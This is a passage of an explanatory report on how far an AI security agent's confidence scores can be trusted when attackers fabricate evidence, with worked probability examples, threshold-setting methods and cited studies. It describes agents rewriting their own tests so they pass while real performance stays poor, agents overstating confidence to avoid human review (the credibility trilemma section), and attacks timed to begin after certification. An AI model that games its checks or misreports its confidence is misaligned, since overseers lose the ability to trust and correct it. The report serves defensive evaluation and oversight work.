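Now suppose an attacker wants the agent to isolate healthy machines and can set off the sensor on a share $f$ of them. The sensor also misfires on 5% of the rest, so the alarm rate on healthy machines is $f+0.05(1-f)=0.05+0.95f$. An alarm then justifies a confidence of

$$\eta(\text{alarm})=\frac{0.95}{0.95+0.05+0.95f}=\frac{0.95}{1+0.95f}.$$

If the attacker fabricates alarms on 20% of healthy machines, 240 in every 1,000 healthy machines have an alarm. 950 in every 1,000 compromised machines still have a real alarm, so the justified confidence is 950/1,190, or 0.80. If the attacker fabricates alarms on every healthy machine, the justified confidence falls to 950/1,950, or 0.49.

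The best achievable accuracy also falls. Let $P_1$ be the distribution of the evidence on compromised machines and $P_0$ its distribution on healthy ones. Any decision rule amounts to choosing a set $A$ of observations on which the agent calls the machine compromised. Since half of the machines are compromised, the accuracy of that rule is

$$\tfrac12P_1(A)+\tfrac12\big(1-P_0(A)\big)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\big(P_1(A)-P_0(A)\big).$$

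The total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions is the largest value of $P_1(A)-P_0(A)$ over all sets $A$. It is 0 if the evidence has the same distribution on both kinds of machine and 1 if the two never produce the same observation. The best accuracy is therefore $(1+\mathrm{TV})/2$. With a single alarm, the distance is the difference between the two alarm rates.

| Healthy machines with a fabricated alarm | Alarm rate on healthy machines | Confidence an alarm justifies | Total variation distance | Best accuracy | Information |
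|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 95% | 0.71 bits |
| 20% | 24% | 0.80 | 0.71 | 85.5% | 0.43 bits |
| All | 100% | 0.49 | 0.05 | 52.5% | 0.03 bits |

In the last row, every healthy machine has an alarm, so a machine without one must be compromised. The best rule is therefore, oddly, to isolate only the machines without alarms, which brings the accuracy slightly above 50%.

Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, state the same limit in terms of errors. If $\alpha$ is the rate at which a rule rejects good cases and $\beta$ the rate at which it accepts bad ones, then

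$$\alpha+\beta\ge 1-\mathrm{TV}.$$

In the last row of the table, the rates of missed intrusions and false alarms must add up to at least 95%. Changing the threshold can lower one rate while raising the other, but it can't make both low. This version of the limit doesn't depend on how common intrusions are.

The justified confidence depends on what share of machines are compromised. If only one in a hundred were, an alarm would justify a confidence of 0.16 that the machine is compromised. If an attacker also fabricated alarms on 20% of healthy machines, it would justify only 0.04.

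An intruder may also silence the sensor. If it does so on 20% of compromised machines, a machine with a silent sensor has a 0.20 probability of being compromised instead of 0.05. The evidence therefore also limits how low a score can be. An operator who treats every machine with a silent sensor as safe will miss 240 of every 1,000 compromised machines instead of 50.

### When the attacker chooses the rate

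If the attacker always fabricated alarms on 20% of healthy machines, the operator could learn this from past outcomes and recalibrate by lowering the score for an alarm to 0.80. The best possible accuracy would still be 85.5%, because recalibration can't recover the lost information.

But the attacker chooses the rate and can change it, as with the false comments on web pages. If the operator knows only that the rate is between 0 and 20%, an alarm could justify a confidence anywhere from 0.80 to 0.95. No calculation on the alarm can narrow this range, because the alarm looks the same whatever the rate is.

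An operator could instead assign probabilities to the possible attack rates and get a single number. If all rates from 0 to 20% are equally likely, an alarm justifies a confidence of 0.87. That is reasonable if the operator has to choose one figure, but it depends on a guess about the attacker's behaviour. An attacker who knows the guess can choose a rate of 20%, and then the right figure is 0.80.

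Counting alarms doesn't settle the matter either. Without an attack, 50% of all machines have an alarm. If an attacker fabricates alarms on 20% of the healthy machines, that rises to 59.5%. But the same increase would occur without any fabrication if real intrusions rose from 50% to about 61% of machines, and an alarm would then justify a confidence of 0.97. The operator therefore can't tell from the count whether to raise or lower the score. They have to investigate some of the machines to find out, and the answer holds only until the attacker changes the fabrication rate again.

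Knowing the exact rate wouldn't protect every healthy machine. Suppose the agent isolates a machine whenever the justified confidence is at least 0.9. An attacker can fabricate alarms on up to 5.8% of healthy machines before the confidence justified by an alarm falls below 0.9. At that rate, the agent isolates 106 of every 1,000 healthy machines instead of 50, even though its score is perfectly calibrated.

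Two operators with the same sensor and the same past results can have ranges of different widths. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, give a similar example of two hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and both measure its accuracy at 94%. One introduced the model through a randomised rollout, records when doctors overrule it and monitors its calibration. The other has only the accuracy figure. Srivastava and Sah conclude that only the first can defend a confident decision to keep using the model. They treat confidence as a property of the decision-maker's evidence rather than of the system. In the alarm example, an operator who regularly investigates a random sample of alarms might be able to show that the attack rate has recently stayed below 2%. That would narrow the range to between 0.93 and 0.95 for as long as the attack rate stayed below 2%.

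### Whether real systems respect the limit

A score that stays within the limit should fall when the evidence gets weaker. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, tested this on Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model. The model answered 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos, first from up to 18 still frames and then from 6. With fewer frames, its mean stated confidence fell only from 0.832 to 0.804, a drop of 3.3%. The mean probability of the chosen answer's token, measured with a separate prompt, rose by 0.6%. Ortiz concludes that confidence doesn't track the amount of evidence.

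The comparison with 67% exaggerates the problem, because many of the questions could be answered from a few frames. Accuracy fell from 76.4% to 72.6%, so a perfectly calibrated score should have fallen by about four points, and stated confidence fell by about three. An operator using a threshold of 0.71 would have seen roughly the right behaviour. Cutting the frames to six reduced the share of questions answered from 63.7% to 53.7%, while the error rate among accepted answers stayed almost the same (9.4% with all the frames and 9.3% with six).

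The token probabilities are better evidence for Ortiz's conclusion. When the model saw only frames from the first half of each video, its accuracy with that prompt fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but the mean probability fell only from 0.871 to 0.861. Ortiz proposes capping the reported confidence at the level the evidence can support (the $\eta$ defined above), but doesn't estimate that level or test the cap.

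Unlike the video frames, which contained the answer to most questions, the evidence available in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) had almost no bearing on the answer. Aggarwal showed twelve models a panel of market data and asked whether an asset's price would be higher some weeks later. The models could answer with a probability, search the web, or decline because nobody could know. Aggarwal counted an answer as a commitment, whatever its probability.

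The models committed in 37.6% of cases when shown a full panel of real data. They committed in 36.8% of cases when everything on the panel except the asset's name was false, with prices and indicators taken from an earlier date and adjusted to be consistent with each other. The difference of −0.8 points has a 90% interval from −4.5 to +2.7. With a shorter panel of real prices and two indicators, they committed in 24.5% of cases.

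The models' mistake was to treat either panel as a reason to commit, since even real indicators are almost useless for predicting the direction of prices a few weeks ahead. Responding similarly to real and false data wasn't a mistake in itself, because the models couldn't tell the two panels apart, and a score computed from a panel can't depend on information the panel doesn't contain.

The models' stated probabilities were much closer to the limit than their decisions were. In a separate experiment on 40 questions, adding a full panel raised the commitment rate from 6.5% to 54.0%, but the average distance of the stated probability from 50% rose only from 4.7 to 7.7 points. A program that accepted only answers with a stated probability at least 15 points from 50% would have let through 7.5% of the decisions instead of 54.0%. An operator can therefore reduce this problem by enforcing the threshold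 in a separate program instead of letting the model decide when to commit.

On the answers the models committed to, their probabilities were still worse than always stating 50%, with a Brier score of 0.281 compared with 0.250. They also ranked the outcomes worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.346. A few market reversals may account for much of this poor performance, because the models tended to follow recent price movements and agreed with each other 90% of the time.

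The averages also hide large differences between models. Three Anthropic models accounted for nearly all of the effect. They committed in 1.4% of cases with the short panel and in 40.3% with the full panel, whether the full panel was real or false. Three other models committed almost every time and four never did, although one of those four mostly gave unreadable answers. Instructing the models to say first whether the question could be answered reduced commitment on the 40 questions from 54.0% to 10.2%. Asking them to be thorough and diligent reduced it only to 47.6%.

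Fabricated news is a harder case, because genuine news does carry information about prices. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) replayed a fake press release from 2000 that cost the company Emulex $2.2 billion of market value within 16 minutes. When asked to trade on it, three recent models sold their whole position every time. Whether that was reasonable depends on how often such press releases are fake. If almost all are genuine, selling may be the best decision available, and the attacker exploits that.

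An agent can also misjudge evidence that no one has manipulated. In *AgenticPosesRanker* (2026), an agent used several physical measures to pick the most realistic way for a drug molecule to fit into a protein. It was right in only two of the four cases where it stated high confidence. The paper describes the confidence as well calibrated to the measures but not to the outcome, because the measures were misleading. In this report's terms, the agent reported how strongly the measures favoured one answer, when it should have reported how often answers with similar measurements are right. Four cases are too few to estimate that frequency.

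### Gathering more evidence

The derivation of the limit holds the evidence fixed, but an agent doesn't have to stop at one alarm. It can query another sensor, search the logs or ask the machine's user. Gathering more evidence is the main way to raise the limit. A second piece of evidence $E_2$ adds the information $I(Y;E_2\mid E)$, which is how much it reveals about the machine beyond what the first piece $E$ already did.

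Suppose the agent adds a second sensor with the same alarm rates as the first and independent errors, and both raise an alarm. The confidence this justifies depends on which sensors the attacker can reach.

| What the attacker can do | Confidence two alarms justify |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.997 |
| Set off the first sensor on every healthy machine, but not the second | 0.95 |
| Set off each sensor on 20% of healthy machines, chosen separately | 0.94 |
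| Set off both sensors together on the same 20% of healthy machines | 0.82 |

If the attacker can't affect the second sensor, its alarm restores the confidence to 0.95, even though the first sensor's alarm has become worthless. But if the attacker can set off both sensors together, the second alarm adds almost nothing to the 0.80 that one alarm justified.

Adding more sensors of this kind doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an attacker can make a share $f$ of healthy machines look exactly like compromised ones in every respect the agent can observe. Any pattern of evidence $e$ that occurs on compromised machines with probability $P_1(e)$ then occurs on healthy ones with probability at least $f P_1(e)$. So the evidence can raise the odds that a machine is compromised by a factor of at most $1/f$. With even prior odds and $f=0.2$, the justified confidence that a machine is compromised can't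 exceed 5/6, or about 0.83, and accuracy can't exceed 90%, however many sensors the agent has.

Gathering more evidence therefore requires the operator to trust that at least one source is beyond the attacker's control, and to trust how the agent finds its sources. If the first alarm includes a link to a page that "confirms" it, the attacker may have written both.

Experiments by Guo and colleagues show the value of evidence from outside the agent. Their agents repeatedly rewrote a program that plays the Atari game Breakout, along with the tests used to judge it. GPT-5.5 ended with a perfect score on its own tests, but its program averaged 7.4 points in the real game, where a human reference player gets 30.5. The researchers then added a hidden test that the agent couldn't see or change and that returned only "accept" or "reject". The average rose to 15.2 points. When the same accept-or-reject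 procedure used the agent's own tests, the average was 7.2, so the improvement came from the outside evidence, not the procedure.

All six models did better with the hidden test than with no protection, although each average covers only three runs, which varied widely. When models could see their scores on the test, GPT-5.5's average fell back to 8.3 points and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro's fell from 35.1 to 12.7, but two other models did about as well as before. An independent source can evidently lose some of its value once the agent being examined, or an attacker, learns how it works.

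### Using signed sources

An operator can also make alarms harder to fabricate by having sensors digitally sign their messages. The sensor attaches a code to each message that only the holder of a secret key can produce, so the agent can check that the message came from the key holder and hasn't been altered. If signatures reduce the largest possible share of healthy machines with fabricated alarms from 20% to 2%, an alarm supports a range of 0.93 to 0.95 instead of 0.80 to 0.95.

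The operator now has to trust everything between the event and the signature. An intruder who steals the key can sign any message, and one who controls the sensor doesn't need the key, because the sensor will sign whatever reading it gets. A signature doesn't help if the attacker causes the sensor to react to something real. In an attack like the staged activity that misled Microsoft's Defender, every alarm would carry a valid signature.

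Anyone who relies on a signature must also trust the software that checks it. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) recalls Ken Thompson's demonstration, four decades ago, that an attacker can hide malicious behaviour in a compiler, the program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, where someone who inspects only the source code won't find it. Dykstra concludes that attackers can plant unexpected behaviour where inspection stops. Signatures move that point further from the attacker, which often helps a great deal, but they don't remove it.

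Dykstra also distinguishes attacks on how evidence is produced from attacks on how it is used. Signatures help only with the first kind. A properly signed report can contain a true statement that misleads the agent, like the analyst's note about memory bounds in the earlier experiment. The signature may also lead the agent to give that statement more weight.

Requiring signatures can also create a new way to silence an alarm. If the agent discards every message with an invalid signature, an intruder who can corrupt messages on the network can make it discard real alarms. The agent should investigate an invalid signature rather than act as if the sensor had sent nothing.

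### Detecting tampering

A tamper detector looks for signs that someone fabricated an alarm. This lets the agent treat suspicious alarms differently, though it doesn't make fabrication harder. The detector's output is one more piece of evidence, so the same limit applies to the alarm and that output together.

Suppose the attacker fabricates alarms on 20% of healthy machines, and the detector flags 90% of those alarms and 5% of all other alarms. Of every 1,000 compromised machines, about 903 have an alarm that the detector doesn't flag. Of every 1,000 healthy machines, 58 have an unflagged alarm, of which 20 are fabricated and 38 are ordinary mistakes. An unflagged alarm therefore justifies a confidence of 0.94, nearly as high as without an attack, while a flagged alarm justifies only 0.21.

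These figures hold only if the detector catches 90% of the fabrications this attacker will use. The operator can measure the rate on known fabrications, but an attacker with access to a similar detector can keep changing the fabricated alarms until most of them pass. If the detector then catches only 10%, an unflagged alarm justifies a confidence of 0.81. An operator who doesn't know whether there is an attacker, or which kind, is left with a range of 0.81 to 0.95, barely narrower than the range without the detector.

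## Setting the threshold for acting without a person, and checking that it holds

The right threshold depends on how much a correct action gains and how much a wrong one costs. Let $G$ be the gain when the security agent isolates a machine that really is compromised, and $L$ the loss when it isolates a healthy one. Both are relative to handing the case to an analyst, which counts as zero. If the machine is compromised with probability $p$, acting alone is worth $pG-(1-p)L$ on average. That is positive when

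$$p>\frac{L}{L+G}.$$

If a wrong isolation costs nine times what a correct one gains, then $G=1$, $L=9$ and the threshold is 0.9.

The rule works only if it uses the true probability. Suppose the agent scores a machine 0.95, but only 80% of the machines with that score are compromised. The operator expects each action to gain $0.95\times1-0.05\times9=0.5$ on average, but each action loses $0.20\times9-0.80\times1=1.0$. An attacker can cause this gap, as in the fabricated-alarm example, where the confidence that an alarm justified fell from 0.95 to 0.80.

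### Review costs and actions that cannot be undone

The gain is measured relative to a review, so it includes only what the agent achieves by acting sooner. If an analyst would isolate the machine ten minutes later anyway, the gain comes from preventing the damage an intruder could do in those ten minutes. If this reduces $G$ from 1 to 0.1, the threshold rises to 0.99. A company with a fast review team should therefore let its agent do less alone.

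Each review also takes staff time. If that time is worth $R$, acting is better whenever $pG-(1-p)L>-R$, so the threshold becomes $(L-R)/(L+G)$. In the original example, $R=0.5$ lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.85, and $R=2$ lowers it to 0.7. An attacker can exploit this by flooding the analysts with cases. Each review then takes longer, which raises $R$, and an agent that adjusts its threshold to the queue will act on weaker evidence. A fixed minimum threshold prevents that, but the extra cases still have to wait.

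Tang and Zheng recommend stating a review budget when evaluating a system that hands cases to people. For example, if 1,000 cases arrive each day, 12% fall below the threshold and each of those takes 20 minutes to review, analysts will spend 40 hours a day on them. Many of the studies they reviewed don't mention where low-confidence cases go. Passing them to a stronger model is cheaper, but that model may repeat the first one's confident errors.

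Some wrong actions can't be undone. Staff can reconnect a machine that the agent isolated by mistake, but they may not be able to restore one that it wiped. If a wrong wipe does 999 times as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold is 0.999. An alarm that justifies at most 0.95 confidence can't meet that threshold alone, whichever model evaluates it. The agent could still isolate the machine at 0.9 confidence and leave the decision to wipe it to a person, who can look for more evidence first.

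### How many cases a check needs

An agent with a true error rate of 1% has a $0.99^n$ chance of making no mistakes in $n$ independent cases. This chance first falls below 5% at $n=299$, so 299 cases without an error support an error rate below 1% at 95% confidence. With one error, the operator needs 473 cases to support the same claim. Supporting a rate below 10% takes 29 cases without an error, while supporting one below 0.1%, which the wiping example would need, takes 2,995.

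Only cases where the agent acted and somebody established the truth count towards these numbers. If the agent acts on one case in five, 299 actions require about 1,500 cases. The cases must also be independent. Three hundred machines from one intrusion may all be easy for the same reason, so the agent's results on them are weak evidence of how it will perform on the next intrusion.

A low average error rate can also hide a threshold that is too low. Suppose half of the agent's actions are right 99% of the time, and the other half, with scores just above the threshold, are right 85% of the time. The overall error rate is 8%, which is below the 10% that a threshold of 0.9 allows. But each action in the lower-scoring half loses 0.5 on average, so the agent should hand those cases to a person. The operator therefore needs enough cases just above the threshold to check their error rate separately.

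### Learn-Then-Test and conformal guarantees

An operator who tries several thresholds and keeps the one that looks best will probably pick one whose result was partly luck. The Learn-Then-Test procedure accounts for this, and Kostka and Chudziak used it to choose the threshold for their fact-checking agents. One version, for an error limit of 10%, works as follows.

1. Fix the score and list the candidate thresholds, from strictest to most lenient, before looking at the test cases.
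2. For each threshold, count the fresh cases that pass it and the errors among them.
3. Calculate the chance of so few errors if the true error rate were 10%.
4. Start with the strictest threshold and continue down the list while that chance is below 5%. Stop at the first threshold that fails, and use the last one that passed.

| Threshold | Cases that pass | Errors | Observed error rate | Chance of so few errors at a true rate of 10% |
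|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 2 | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 0.95 | 200 | 9 | 4.5% | below 1% |
| 0.90 | 300 | 26 | 8.7% | about 25% |

The procedure picks 0.95. The observed error rate at 0.90 is also below the limit, but that could easily be luck. The procedure can end up with a threshold whose error rate is too high only if it accepts the first such threshold on the list, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

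Conformal prediction gives a different guarantee, which limits how often a list of answers omits the right one. For each past case, the operator records the model's error, for instance as 1 minus the probability it gave to the right answer. With 99 past cases and a limit of 10%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest error. For a new case, the program lists every answer whose error would be at or below the cut-off. If the new case resembles the old ones, the error for its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so the list contains that answer at least 90% of the time.

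An agent could act only when the list has a single answer, but the 90% guarantee is an average over all cases and may not hold for those alone. Suppose 200 of 1,000 cases get a list with one answer. The guarantee allows about 100 misses across the 1,000 cases, and if all of them fell among the 200, half of the agent's actions would be wrong.

Both methods need correct outcomes and a score that stays the same after the test. Learn-Then-Test, in the form above, also needs independent cases from the same source as the later ones. Conformal prediction needs a slightly weaker condition called exchangeability, which means that the old and new cases were equally likely to arrive in any order. An attacker who chooses cases after the operator has set the threshold violates both assumptions. In *JevAdvBench*, for example, one threshold let through no errors on repeated clean requests but let through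 wrong actions on 41% of those with a planted command.

### The Laya study

A threshold can also miss its target without an attacker. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (Nandakishore, 2026) tested the open typed decision model Laya on 400 synthetic cases about agent logs, customer service, invoices and security incidents, with five questions per case. Nandakishore fixed the plan for calibration and thresholds before fitting anything. He aimed for an error rate of at most 10% among the answers the system accepted without escalation.

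The study had two tracks. In the first, Nandakishore took the released model, fitted the correction and the threshold on 200 of the 400 cases, and tested them on the other 200. In the second, he retrained the model, used 240 separate cases for fitting, and tested on all 400. The plan for both tracks was to choose the correction, out of six, that best fitted the fitting cases, and then the lowest threshold with an error rate of at most 10% on those same cases.

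| | Released model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Error rate on the fitting cases | 9.2% | 8.7% |
| Error rate on new cases | 14.0% | 10.3% |
| 95% interval for new cases | 11.4% to 16.9% | 8.6% to 12.4% |
| Share of answers accepted | 67% | 58% |

The released model clearly missed the target. The retrained model also missed it, but its result is consistent with a true error rate of 10%. On both tracks, the accepted answers were 6 to 8 percentage points more accurate than a random selection of the same size, so the score helped to find the errors.

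Nandakishore traced the miss to using the same cases for the correction and the threshold. The plan specified isotonic regression, a flexible correction that can fit accidental patterns in a small sample. It gave low scores to many of the errors in the fitting cases, which made the threshold look safer than it was. With temperature scaling, a much simpler correction, and a threshold of 0.75, the error rate was 9.4% on the fitting cases and 10.0% on the new ones. Alternatively, requiring the upper end of the error estimate to be below 10%, much as Learn-Then-Test does, would have raised the threshold to 0.80 and given an error rate of 10.1%, with 53% of answers accepted. He worked out both alternatives after seeing the results, so they need a fresh test.

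Correcting the score helped because the released model was underconfident, with an average confidence of 55% and an accuracy of 77%. Without correction, a threshold of 0.70 would have accepted only 19% of the answers, though 99.5% of those were right. With it, the system accepted far more answers, including more wrong ones.

The 14% average also doesn't show how bad some individual errors were. The corrected system rated the severity of one security incident as 3 when the reference answer was 4, and no threshold could have caught the error because the system's confidence was 1.0. The five questions in each case weren't independent, which made the interval for accuracy about 19% wider than if they had been. The 1,000 test answers therefore provided only as much information about accuracy as about 710 independent ones.

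The answers counted as correct came from another language model, whose answers agreed with each other only 73.5% of the time, so "error" here means disagreement with that model. The results also didn't carry over to a new task. When Nandakishore asked the released model to check 120 claims about 24 invented documents, it was right 62% of the time, and no threshold he tried brought the error rate down to 10%.

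### Attackers who wait for the test to end

Even a valid test with enough independent cases covers only the period of the test. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) considers an attacker who can interfere with an agent but does nothing until an evaluator has certified it. The attacker can see when the agent is certified and still has access afterwards. The evaluator doesn't watch the agent after certification and can't withdraw the certificate.

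Until certification, everything the evaluator sees has the same distribution as it would with no attacker. The certificate therefore comes at the same time and with the same probability. Suppose the evaluator certifies unattacked agents with probability at least $1-\gamma$, and each certified agent then does $H$ tasks. If the attacker can raise the rate of violations from $p_0$ to $v$, the expected number of additional violations is at least

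$$H\,(v-p_0)\,(1-\gamma).$$

If an attack raises an agent's violation rate from 1% to 50%, and the agent has a 95% chance of being certified, the attack causes about 465 additional violations on average over 1,000 tasks. A stricter test lowers this number only if it also certifies fewer unattacked agents. The test's guarantee still holds, because it limits only the chance of certifying an agent whose violation rate is high during the test.

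Singh tested this on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tool-using tasks, with an agent based on GPT-4.1 mini. The agent passed in all 48 runs. Each run then continued for four banking tasks, once with the attack and once without. There were 96 violations in 192 attacked tasks and none in the 191 completed tasks without an attack.

Hiding the certificate may not help much. In another experiment, a language model controlled the attack and received only noisy hints about whether the test was still running. It estimated the chance that the test had ended at 7% on average during the test and 74% afterwards. With uninformative hints, the averages were 14% and 49%. The informative hints also led to more violations, 2.07 per run compared with 1.41, but that difference is no longer clear if the missing outcomes are counted in the least favourable way.

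The remedy is to keep monitoring the agent and be able to stop it. Singh's monitor compares the violations so far with a reference rate, and permanently stops the agent when they would be much more likely under higher rates. With a reference rate of 22.5% and a 5% chance of a false alarm, violations can exceed the number expected at that rate by at most about 22 over 100 tasks and 257 over 10,000. As a share of tasks, this excess falls from about 22% to less than 3%.

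In 48 runs of up to 24 tasks, the monitor cut average violations per run from 12.0 to 3.8, even though the attacker knew the rule and could see the monitor's running total. It stopped 45 runs early, so the agent completed only about 12 tasks on average. At the original rate, 12 tasks would have produced about 6 violations, so stopping early explains much of the reduction. The rest presumably came from the attacker holding back to avoid an alarm.

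The monitor needs reliable data on outcomes, which the security agent often lacks for machines it leaves alone. Stopping the agent also can't reverse a wipe it has already carried out.

### The behavioural credibility trilemma

Training can itself push an agent to overstate its confidence, if the agent gets a reward for acting without a person. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, prove that an agent can't fully achieve all three of these goals when approval depends on its reported confidence:

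- Helpfulness: the agent always chooses the action with the highest task reward.
- Calibration: it reports the true probability that each action will succeed.
- Autonomy: the operator's rule approves every action.

In the model, the agent knows the probability $p$ that its action will succeed, but the operator doesn't. The agent reports a confidence $r$, and the rule approves the action if $r$ is at least a threshold $t$. The main assumption is that on some tasks even the most helpful action has a success probability below $t$.

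The proof is short. On such a task, a helpful agent chooses the best action, and a calibrated one reports that action's true probability, which is below $t$, so the rule doesn't approve it. The agent can meet two of the three goals by giving up the third. It can hand these tasks to a person, overstate its confidence, or choose a safer but less useful action whose true probability is high enough to pass, if there is one.

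This part of the result shouldn't worry most operators, because they set the threshold precisely to keep the agent from acting alone on such tasks. The incentive to lie is more important. Suppose training gives the agent

$$-w_C\,(r-p)^2+w_A\,q(r)\,R,$$

where $q(r)$ is the probability of approval, $R$ is the task reward, and $w_C$ and $w_A$ are the weights on calibration and autonomy. An honest report below the threshold earns zero. Raising it to exactly $t$ costs $w_C(t-p)^2$ and earns $w_AR$, so overstating pays whenever

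$$w_A R>w_C\,(t-p)^2.$$

With a threshold of 0.9 and a true probability of 0.7, the squared gap is 0.04. If $R=1$, the agent gains by overstating when the weight on autonomy exceeds 4% of the weight on calibration. At 9%, it gains by reporting 0.9 whenever the true probability is between 0.6 and 0.9.

Replacing the sharp threshold with a gradual rise in the chance of approval doesn't remove the agent's incentive to overstate its confidence. When the autonomy weight is small, the agent's best report is still too high by roughly $w_AR\,q'(p)/(2w_C)$. Honest reporting is optimal only if the chance of approval is constant, which would mean ignoring the score. Overstatement is also slow to detect. By the formula Lovén and colleagues use, about 600 outcomes at the same reported score are enough to detect an overstatement of 0.1 with 5% error rates, and about 2,400 are enough for an overstatement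 of 0.05.

Their experiment supports the arithmetic more than it shows how agents behave, because a program selected the responses and no model learned to overstate its confidence. Qwen-2.5-7B answered 100 tasks up to 32 times each, with token probabilities as the confidence score. The program, which knew the right answers, then selected the response with the highest payoff. Without a reward for approval, selection halved the Brier score. When the autonomy weight was four times the calibration weight, the Brier score was 41% higher than without the approval reward. On tasks below the 0.7 threshold, selection with an approval reward put 66% of the scores between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19% for single responses. Two other models gave similar results.

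### Changing the approval rule or the incentives

An operator can sometimes get the right approvals by raising the threshold, even though the agent still overstates its confidence in some actions. If the operator wants to approve every action that is at least 90% likely to succeed, and the autonomy reward $w_AR$ is 0.25% of the calibration weight, they can set the threshold at $0.9+\sqrt{0.0025}=0.95$. The agent then reports 0.95 for actions with a probability of success between 0.90 and 0.95, so they pass. For actions below 0.90, the penalty for overstating enough to pass is larger than the reward.

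This correction works only if the operator knows the weights, the reward is the same for every task, and the agent doesn't switch to a different action. It also fails when the reward exceeds 1% of the calibration weight, because the threshold would have to be above 1. High thresholds therefore leave little room for it.

Lovén and colleagues propose two other solutions, both of which give up some autonomy. The operator can decide in advance which tasks the agent must hand over to a competent person or system, and enforce that decision with a separate program. Alternatively, a separate model can report the confidence and be rewarded only for accuracy. That model needs the same information as the agent, and even small errors near the threshold will let some bad actions through.

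The simplest change is to stop rewarding approval. The calibration reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, for instance, has no term for approval. But a developer may bring the same incentive back by then keeping whichever version of the agent asks for help least often.

The theorem also depends on a strict definition of calibration, in which each action's score equals its chance of success. Ordinary calibration is easier to satisfy, because a constant score can meet it. The agent from earlier succeeds on 99% of one half of its tasks and 85% of the other, so it meets the ordinary definition if it reports 0.92 for everything. Every action then passes a threshold of 0.9, including those in the 85% half, which should go to a person.

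### Permission and other claims a score cannot carry

Even an accurate score is evidence only about the outcome it predicts. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (Alzahrani, 2026) argues that developers should verify each claim about an agent separately and record the evidence for it and the conditions under which it holds. Each claim gets one of four verdicts: supported, unsupported, unresolved or not evaluated. "Unresolved" means the experiment couldn't distinguish between the possible explanations, so developers shouldn't treat it as weak support.

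Alzahrani's example is an agent that manages a portfolio in a simulated market and contains no language model. A runtime check accepts or rejects the agent's forecasts. When he bypassed the check, the results didn't visibly change, so good results can't show that such a check is working or even switched on. The agent also gets up to three more attempts when a forecast fails. If a bad forecast has a 5% chance of passing each time, the chance that at least one passes in four attempts is as much as 20%.

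Alzahrani separates the quality of a decision from its calibration, its provenance and its admissibility, meaning whether the action satisfies the operator's constraints. Permission to act isn't on his list, but admissibility comes closest. For the security agent, the separate claims might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This machine is probably compromised | A score calibrated on similar cases |
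| Isolating it is worth the risk | The score and the costs of each outcome |
| The records are genuine | Provenance and independent sources |
| The agent may isolate this machine | The operator's rules and the machine's status |
| The agent will still be reliable next month | Continued monitoring |

A 0.99 probability that a hospital computer is compromised doesn't give the agent authority to disconnect it during an operation. A higher probability wouldn't either, because it would only be stronger evidence of the intrusion. The rules for what the agent may do should therefore be in a separate program that it can't change. Alzahrani's agent has such a program for its trading limits, so a faulty or manipulated component can make worse decisions but can't expand what the agent is permitted to do. He didn't test an attack on that program.

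### A checklist for claims of calibration

A buyer can ask a vendor or developer these questions:

1. What exactly does the score predict, and who determined the right answers?
2. How many independent cases did you test, and did you keep them separate from the cases used to fit the correction and choose the threshold?
3. What is the upper limit on the error rate among automatic actions, and how accurate are the actions just above the threshold?
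4. How many cases go to people each day, and what happens when there are too many?
5. Did you test attackers who knew the defence and could try repeatedly?
6. Does anything in training or model selection reward the agent for avoiding review?
7. Who checks outcomes after deployment, including cases where the agent did nothing, and who can stop it?
8. Which program enforces the limits on what the agent may do, whatever its score?
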